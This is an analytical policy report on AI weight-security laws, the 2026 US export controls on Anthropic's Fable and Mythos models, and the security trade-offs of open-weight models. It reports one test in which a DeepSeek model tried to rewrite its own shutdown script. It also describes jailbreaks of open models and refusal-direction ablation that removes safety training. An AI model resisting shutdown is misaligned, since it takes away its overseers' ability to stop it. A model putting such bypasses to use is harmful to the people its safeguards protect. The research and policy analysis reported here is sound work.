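|---|---|---|---|
| US defence act, section 1512 | Department of Defense | Its own AI systems | None; it answers to Congress |
| US defence act, section 1513 | Companies that supply or host AI for the department | The AI it acquires, including weights, code, data and methods | Loss of contracts, once the rules apply |
| NIST profile and overlays | No private company | AI systems generally | None |
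| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Unreleased weights, as their own framework promises | $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | "Large" developers above 10²⁶ operations | Nonpublic weights, to a federal minimum | $1 million per violation per day |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2027) | Makers of high-risk systems | The system, against manipulation | €15 million or 3% of world turnover |
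| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | The model and its physical infrastructure | €15 million or 3% of world turnover |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | The product, throughout its support period | €15 million or 2.5% of world turnover |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | The AI system, from design to disposal | None |
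| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers of advanced models above 10²⁶ operations | No specific asset; a general duty to manage risk | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

For large companies, the European limits are the higher of the two figures. A developer with $20 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to $600 million for violating Article 55. For the same developer, a $1 million fine in California would equal less than half an hour of sales, and the maximum Korean fine would equal about half a minute of sales.

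The difference matters for the hypothetical company described earlier, which would not spend $20 million a year on a security measure that saved it only $8 million. The measure would become worth buying if skipping it added $12 million a year in expected fines. If the company had $20 billion in sales, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, so skipping the measure would only have to raise the yearly chance of a full fine by 2 percentage points. A single Californian fine would be too small even if it were certain. However, regulators rarely impose the maximum, and some companies will comply to avoid bad publicity, whatever the fine.

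### One stolen model, three sets of rules

Suppose this developer discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of a model it planned to release next month. As far as anyone knows, the thief has not used the model to harm anyone.

Before the theft, California's SB 53 required the developer to publish how it protected unreleased weights and to do what it had published. If the developer did both and the intruder still got in, it has not broken that duty. It may not have to report the theft either, because the text of SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". State officials might therefore learn of the theft only after someone had used the model to cause harm.

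The European Union requires the developer to give its model "adequate" protection. If the developer has signed the code of practice, it must also name the attackers it intends to stop, including at least non-state outsiders and its own insiders. This standard is close to RAND's third security level. The code calls for a register of every device that holds the model's weights, strong encryption, tight limits on which people and software can read the weights, and checks on staff with access. After a serious breach that includes the theft of weights, the developer should send a first report to the EU's AI Office within five days. A developer that hasn't signed the code has no such deadline if the theft has harmed nobody. The EU's rules may not apply at all to a model that the developer never offers or uses in Europe.

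The code sensibly exempts developers from its security commitments for models that are less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. Stealing such a model would be pointless, because the thief could download a better one.

**The United Kingdom.** The voluntary code calls for "proportionate" protection of confidential weights. A developer that ignored this advice has broken no AI law and has no duty to tell an AI regulator about the theft of a frontier model. If the intruder also took personal data, such as a customer list, data-protection law would normally require the developer to report that breach within 72 hours.

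Two bills in Congress would close the gap in California's reporting rule. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), proposed in June, would also cover failed attempts that had a credible prospect of success. Reports of failed attempts could warn other developers while the same attackers are still looking for a target.

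### Should the rules be mandatory?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it feared falling behind less careful rivals. That is a good argument for binding rules. A law that applied to all the leading developers in its jurisdiction would remove much of the competitive pressure among them, though it would not bind competitors in China.

Experience with defence contractors also suggests that unchecked promises are unreliable. Before CMMC, contractors largely vouched for their own compliance with the security terms in their contracts. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined a small group of contractors and found that they did not consistently use required measures such as strong passwords and two-step login. The Pentagon introduced outside assessments under CMMC to address such failures.

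Those assessments are expensive for small firms. The Pentagon estimated that a common type, valid for three years, would cost a small contractor about $105,000 and a larger one about $118,000, not counting the security measures themselves. That cost is 3.5% of three years' sales for a company that sells $1 million a year, but less than 0.01% for one that sells $1 billion. If section 1513 follows the same model, start-ups may give up defence work, leaving the Pentagon with fewer and larger suppliers.

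The laws aimed at frontier models avoid most of this by exempting small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, said it focused "only on the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But the size tests can miss companies whose model weights could be very valuable to a foreign state. The weight-security duties in both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply only above a minimum revenue, so a laboratory that had spent $3 billion on research and sold nothing would be exempt. A test based on spending alone would fit the risk better.

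Thresholds based on computing power also go out of date. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model two years later with an eighth of the computing, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. That is well below the American threshold and just above the European one. The Commission can change its threshold and designate models that fall below it. The FRONTIER Act would direct officials to consider efficiency gains but would only let them raise the threshold. This protects small developers as computing gets cheaper, but officials could not lower the threshold to cover a model that had become dangerous despite being trained with less computing.

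None of the binding laws in the table contains a detailed technical checklist. They require "adequate" or "appropriate" protection and leave the details to codes and standards, which are easier to revise. The White House's objection to checklists, which these laws avoid, has some force because attackers change their methods faster than legislators change laws. A statute from 2022 would probably not have mentioned prompt injection. But leaving the details to codes and standards also creates uncertainty, as Europe's postponed high-risk duties show.

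RAND identifies four conditions for effective compliance: a capable institution, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. SB 53 has enforcement but sets no clear minimum and requires no security audit. The EU has strong fines and a fairly clear code, but their effectiveness depends on whether the AI Office has enough specialists to judge a laboratory's defences. The FRONTIER Act meets all four conditions on paper, but it would require creating an office, licensing assessors and writing three sets of rules in 180 days, which looks optimistic given that CMMC took six years.

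SB 53 and the EU's fining powers are too recent to show whether they reduce thefts, so the best evidence comes from ordinary cybersecurity. The British government reports that organisations with its basic security certificate, Cyber Essentials, make 92% fewer cyber-insurance claims. Companies that choose to get a certificate are probably more careful to begin with, which would explain part of the difference. Stronger evidence comes from American laws that require companies to tell people when their data leaks. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared states that adopted these laws at different times and found that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average.

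That is a modest benefit, and AI developers differ from retailers because nobody can cancel stolen weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card. But a duty to report thefts privately to the government places little burden on developers until a theft happens, and it doesn't tell engineers how to build anything, so it largely avoids the objections about checklists and obsolescence. It would also help fill the gap in evidence that makes stricter rules hard to judge. For now, the United States can't even reliably keep its voluntary information-sharing system in force. The 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share details of attacks lapsed on 30 January 2026, and Congress revived it in February, but only until the end of September.

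## Can a government hold back a model on security grounds?

In June 2026 the American government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two strongest models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. They depended on an untested reading of export law, and the government withdrew them before a court could rule on it. So a government can hold back a model in practice, if the developer is within its reach and has not already published the weights. It is still unclear whether American law allows this, and the voluntary procedure the government has since drawn up is secret.

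### From Mythos to the June order

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Until then, the Trump administration had mostly been removing AI rules. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. PPC Land describes the return to government review, 17 months later, as a full circle.

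The change began in early May, when the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee testing before release. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed this as an admission that technology companies cannot regulate themselves (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). A day later, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers for early access to their models, according to the accounting firm EY.

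A draft executive order called for 90 days of early access. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, writes that he rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump told reporters America was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". On 2 June he signed a version that cut early access to 30 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

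How much that cut matters depends on how far ahead American developers are. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A 90-day wait would use up a quarter of a 12-month lead and half of a 6-month one, while a 30-day wait would use up between a twelfth and a sixth. These fractions overstate the loss, because the developer can keep building its next model during the review. With a 30-day wait, it mainly loses a month of sales and perhaps some customers to rivals that did not wait.

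### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), describes a five-step process for bringing models with strong hacking skills from the laboratory to the market. Developers may choose whether to follow it.

1. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", using classified benchmarks of cyber skill. Other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, play no part in the designation.
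2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. The government has to protect the developer's secrets, including from its own insiders.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" to receive the model next, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.
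5. The developer releases the model to everyone else when it is ready to.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before its public release. A developer that finished a model on 1 September could show it to the government that day, give it to partners on 1 October and release it in November or later.

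That head start is useful only if partners find flaws and someone fixes them before attackers have a similar model. The order therefore also creates a vulnerability clearinghouse, led by the Treasury. If a bank and a water company both use a new model to scan the same software, they will find many of the same flaws, and its maintainers, who may be a handful of volunteers, will get duplicate reports that aren't sorted by urgency. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, confirm that the flaws are real and decide which patches are most urgent. It may also end up holding a list of unrepaired flaws in widely used software, which would make it an attractive target for attackers.

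Keeping the benchmarks secret is easy to defend. A published test would show attackers which skills the government fears most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But developers cannot run a secret test themselves, so they have to ask the government.

The order states that the section setting up the voluntary procedure does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applies only to that section. Another clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used some of them ten days later.

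### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, which notifies one company that specific exports now need a licence. This one covered access to either model by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

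| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Open to the public | Selected organisations | Not yet released |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | About 100 American organisations | A small group of partners |
| From 1 July | Access returns worldwide | Controls lifted | A small group of partners |
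| From 8 July | Open to the public | No export controls | Cleared for broad release |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports that gave some. According to these reports, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get past Fable's safeguards and reach its hacking skills, such as finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. The researchers worked for Amazon.

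Anthropic gave a much less alarming account, in which the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the model identified a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Anthropic found that other public models could identify them too, without any bypass. It added that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked capabilities.

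A model can't fix a flaw without finding it, so an attacker could make the same everyday request as a defender. How dangerous the answer is depends on how serious the flaws are and whether the attacker could have learned about them elsewhere. The two accounts differ on this, and the government does not appear to have published its evidence. It may have had good reason not to, if the evidence included a working attack.

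Anthropic's more general argument is stronger. The company suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If one narrow bypass justified a recall, hardly any model could stay on the market. The government could reply that a bypass matters more when it unlocks more dangerous skills. That's true, but it applies here only if this bypass unlocked such skills, which Anthropic denies.

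The remedy also fitted the problem badly. A bypass works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy, but if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the criminal could have continued to use Fable. The letter kept Anthropic's foreign engineers away from models whose safeguards the government wanted improved. Operators of critical infrastructure also lost Mythos 5, the kind of tool the order of 2 June was meant to give them.

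On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in a letter to Anthropic and allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and those partners.

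Fable 5 stayed offline until a third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the danger that a product reaches a forbidden user (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). He also wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, but it had said on 12 June that it was already monitoring for jailbreaks, so outsiders can't easily tell what changed.

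### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter of 12 June. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

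Both powers apply to exports, and the usual way to export a model is to send someone its weights. A foreign customer of Fable 5 receives only the model's answers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's export office advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June, and companies rely on them. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give Commerce power over remote use, which would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

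Mayer Brown also questions whether a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, is a "technology" under export law. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify one. An earlier rule from January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered only weights.

The military-intelligence ground describes the danger more persuasively. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive skills give it a factual basis, and the White House has accused a Chinese company of distilling Fable. But the regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter applied even to a programmer in Canada.

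Legion LegalTech, an American legal software firm, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the directive, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had Canadian programmers and had been building Fable 5 into its products. It argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The case would have been hard to win, because the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review. Legion's best hope was to show that Commerce had acted outside its powers.

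Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access, so no judge decided the question. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of the firm's lawyers says that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She was Legion's advocate, but she is right that the legal question remains open. Commerce could send a similar letter, and another customer would have to start a new case.

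If remote use does count as an export, not just Anthropic but any American cloud company whose foreign customers or staff use a capable model might need licences. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a temporary classification with technical thresholds, so that developers would know before launch which models the government considers dangerous.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

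On 26 June, the day of the partial relief for Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but the government asked it not to. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step while the administration worked out a "repeatable process" for future releases, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

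The repeatable process was due by 1 August, 60 days after the executive order. An official said the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). However, the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October, when Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) asked which models it covers and whether developers may still share their models with foreign governments.

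The administration did publish a different agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models' dangerous capabilities and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check that the monitoring works. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. The accord covers how companies control their models but does not specify what happens if the government wants to hold one back.

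### Voluntary vetting or licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, is the main critic of the arrangement. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the government now sets the standards for powerful models, chooses who may use them early and decides when the public gets them, all without authority from Congress. OpenAI "voluntarily" limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Conner thinks the threat implicit in that episode makes the programme voluntary in name only.

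The GPT-5.6 case supports Conner. A company that wanted to launch a product waited until officials approved, as it would under a licence. The Anthropic case is less clear. Conner writes that the administration is punishing companies that don't comply with its requests, but Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch, and it couldn't have refused the new framework, which didn't yet exist. No developer is publicly known to have turned down a request to delay a model, so outsiders can't be sure what would happen to one that did.

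Conner also worries about favouritism. A president could secretly give an ally's company early access or hold up a critic's model. Conner offers these as hypothetical cases and has no evidence that either has happened. But the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Since February, the Department of Defense has been fighting in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk". That dispute and the government's silence about its reasons for the June letter make it hard to rule out a political motive.

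The case for voluntary vetting is mainly practical. BGR calls the framework a workable starting point because it imposes no new mandatory rules. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that a developer doesn't, and a voluntary scheme let them begin using that knowledge within months, while Congress was still debating bills. Even Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, writes that few people would object to the order's cyber-defence measures on their own.

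These are good arguments for the vetting but not for keeping the procedure secret. The government could publish who decides, how long they have and how a developer can appeal while still classifying the benchmarks, just as tax authorities publish the tax code without revealing what triggers an audit.

The two sides disagree less about whether the government should be able to hold back a model than the word "licensing" suggests. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic, which lost its models for 18 days, also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical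 facts".

A statute along those lines would resolve most of the objections to the June letter, but acting under it would take longer. A hearing before every restriction would be of little use against a flaw that attackers could exploit within hours, so Congress would probably have to let officials act first and justify the restriction within days.

### What did the restrictions cost?

The known facts are mostly about how long access was restricted. Fable's customers lost access for at least 18 days, and the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 had gone without it for two weeks. GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to approval for general release in 12 days, well under the 30 days that the order allows for government access alone.

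An 18-day outage is long for a business. A cloud service that promises to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about nine hours a year, and 18 days is 432 hours. But Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most customers could switch to a weaker one. Switching would have been hardest for companies that had rebuilt a product around Fable, but few can have done so in the three days it was available.

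Legion claimed in its lawsuit that each day of the directive disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S*, but the suit ended before anyone tested the claim. On 30 June, the day the government withdrew the letter, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical forecasting firm Stratfor, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals win foreign sales.

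Nobody appears to have measured how many customers left Anthropic, where they went or whether they came back. In the short run, the most likely winner was OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, rather than a Chinese company. The longer-term effect on trust could be larger. Foreign banks and allied governments that saw Washington switch off a model overnight have a reason to keep a second supplier, or a copy of an open-weight model on their own machines. Data on customers' model choices before and after 12 June could show whether they did so, but GPT-5.6 and other launches in the following weeks would make the effect hard to isolate.

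### When a developer holds back its own models

By late November, Anthropic was holding back models without being ordered to. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, describes voluntary steps towards the legislation he wants. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the software that detects and blocks dangerous requests, improve. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also limited internal use of one frontier model pending more tests, and is moving more than 100 technical staff from building stronger models to safety and security work. Existing models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, remain on sale.

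Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better protect its weights and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January.

Anthropic slowed down alone nine months after dropping its promise to pause. Unlike under that promise, it now chooses when to stop and for how long. Its smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

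A voluntary pause avoids the problems of the June letter, since nobody has to stretch a statute and customers don't lose a model they already use. But it binds only one company, which also decides when its classifiers are good enough. Rojas notes that OpenAI and Google have kept releasing frequent updates. If one of them releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, attackers can use it, and Anthropic will have given up sales for little gain in security.

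Amodei proposes making some of these steps law. His principles include risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and limits on how quickly companies can use new models to build better ones. Rojas reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on improving capabilities, while Amodei recommends that the law require 60 days or more. Amodei also wants states to be free to set stricter rules than Congress in most areas, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. That would conflict with the FRONTIER Act's limits on state rules.

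Holding back a release prevents customers from misusing a model, but it doesn't stop a spy from stealing the weights, which are already on the developer's servers. The government's 30-day review doesn't prevent theft either, and it gives another group of people access to the model before its release. Of these measures, only delaying training until the protections are ready directly reduces the risk of theft.

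## Does publishing a model's weights help or harm security?

Publishing the weights of an ordinary model probably helps security more than it harms it. Users gain control over their own copy, and criminals gain little that they couldn't already get. The strongest open-weight models are harder to judge, because by late 2026 they could break into small, undefended company networks on their own, and nobody can recall them once they are published. But withholding such a model protects people only until another developer publishes an equally capable one, which has recently taken months.

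### What users gain

Users can host an open-weight model privately, so no data goes back to the developer, and can build on a version that the developer cannot change or withdraw. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts both as benefits. A hospital in Lyon could run a Chinese or American model this way without patient records leaving the building. An open-weight model would have given the companies that lost access to Fable 5 in June a fallback, and Hugging Face used one in July when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on its network.

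A model's size limits how many people can run it themselves. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* (2026). Even at half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, and running the model requires at least a server full of expensive chips. Most users will rent a copy from a hosting company instead. They have to trust the host with their data, but they can choose one in their own country and switch to another.

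Advocates of openness also say that outsiders can inspect the model, as programmers inspect open-source software. Nobody can read trillions of weights the way a programmer reads source code, but researchers with the weights can still do much that an API doesn't allow, such as measuring the model's internal activity or retraining it to see what changes. AISI says some of its safety research depends on this. Researchers are likely to find weaknesses this way, but they are much less likely to be able to certify that a model has no backdoor, since they don't know what input would trigger it.

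### What publication takes away

Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor, repair or withdraw the model.

Some safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers, are separate programs that run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy of the model comes without them. In tests by Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

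Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in effect when the weights are published, but anyone who has the weights can undo it. One way is to train the model on some harmful requests paired with helpful answers. Another way requires no training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the internal activity of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests, and found a single pattern in each model that controlled refusal. When they erased it, the models mostly stopped refusing and kept nearly all their other abilities. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, puts the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at a few thousand dollars of computing.

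Attackers may be able to get past an open-weight model's safeguards with little effort. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed that model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which sells the closed Claude models, but government testers at AISI, which has no competing product, had much the same experience with other Chinese models. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the AISI testers just asked again.

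### Measuring what a model adds

Criminals already have search engines, hacking tools, stolen accounts and older models. The marginal-risk test counts only what a newly published model adds to these:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't

If gangs would break into 100 companies a year without a new model and 104 with it, the model's marginal risk is 4 break-ins a year. Defenders can use the model too, so a full account would subtract the attacks it helps them prevent.

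The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) applied this test in a July 2024 report to the White House. It concluded that the government should not restrict the publication of weights, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). But it wanted officials to track how long open models take to match closed ones, and to keep restrictions available in case the evidence changed, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It also admitted that even with perfect forecasts of what models can do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" (quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024)).

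That was a reasonable conclusion for 2024, when a model mostly gave a would-be hacker information that was already on the web. But a model that can move through a network on its own supplies skilled labour, which most criminals are short of. AISI estimates that one of its simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, which would cost $2,000 at a hypothetical $100 an hour. A full-length attempt costs an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, Z.ai's June model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On average, neither model completed the attack, but at those prices an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

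The test also weakens over time, because each release raises the baseline for the next one. In the example above, the second developer would compare its model with 104 break-ins, not 100. If ten releases in a row each add 4%, the total reaches 148, although none of the ten looked dangerous by itself. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, argues for judging Chinese models by their absolute capabilities rather than by how far they trail American ones, and the same reasoning applies here. But an absolute limit would protect nobody if it stopped a developer from publishing a model when an equally dangerous one was already on thousands of hard disks. It seems sensible to use an absolute limit for the first open model to reach a new level of danger, and the marginal test for those that follow.

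### How far behind are open models?

AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking skill by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. It tests models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated company networks, where the model has to carry out a long attack unaided. One such network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to take over.

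AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together in July and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In December, AISI tested the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on newer networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports the results.

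| Open-weight model, 2026 | Source | Result | Closed models for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 on short tasks | Opus 4.5 was 5 months older |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | UK AISI | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, and with Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones | Opus 4.6 was 4 months older, Opus 4.5 almost 7 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | UK AISI and CAISI | Reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average; finished it in 1 of 10 attempts | The best American models reached step 28.5 on average; one finished in 7 of 10 |
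| GLM-5.3 (August) | Fasano and colleagues | Built complete exploits unaided | Claude Mythos Preview could do so in April |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Martin | Took over a small company network in 3 of 10 attempts | Claude Mythos 5, from June, managed 2 of 10 |

Kimi K3 had a clear weakness in exploiting browser flaws. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 on average. GLM-5.3 was a bigger step. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw it complete 3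 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, a record for an open model in the firm's tests.

The difference between 3 successes in 10 and 2 in 10 could easily be luck, so it is best to treat K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 as equals. Neither could break into AISI's hardest network, but two newer OpenAI models had already done so. The best closed models are therefore still ahead, though Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best models in 2027.

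These networks are easier targets than most real ones because they have no active defenders. The Last Ones also contains a deliberate route in and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI says its December results don't necessarily show that either model could get into a well-defended network. However, the comparison with closed models overstates how useful those models are to criminals, because AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards in the July tests, which a criminal can't do. K3.1 Pro trails the frontier, but it may be about the best hacking model available to someone who could never get an account for Mythos 5.

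There is less evidence of harm outside the laboratory. The House committees cite public reports that whoever breached several large South Korean banks in September and October used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals use these models, but the attacker might have got in with another tool, so it's unclear how much the model helped.

Tom Uren argued in Lawfare in June that the progress of open models made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. His argument now looks a few months premature. Fasano and colleagues say the limited release of Mythos Preview let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open model existed. That figure covers vulnerabilities found, not fixed, and comes from the company that ran the programme, but it's the best available argument that a head start of four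 or five months is worth having.

### Filtering out the hacking lessons

Moonshot tried another approach with K3.1 Pro, keeping cyberattack material out of the training data. Users can't talk a model into using a skill it never learned. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%.

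Without filtering, the new model would have scored 57.5 percentage points higher than its predecessor. With filtering it scored 48 points higher, so filtering removed about a sixth of the increase. The same result looks more favourable as a failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of the test, but a criminal can retry a failed attack.

The filtering probably had only a modest effect for two reasons. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so filtering the new material couldn't remove knowledge already in K3. Second, hacking is largely programming. Someone who writes an exploit has to read unfamiliar code, find the mistake in it, run a program, see what went wrong and try again, and coding assistants are trained to do the same things. Moonshot probably couldn't have cut the hacking score much further without making the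 model worse at programming, which its customers don't want.

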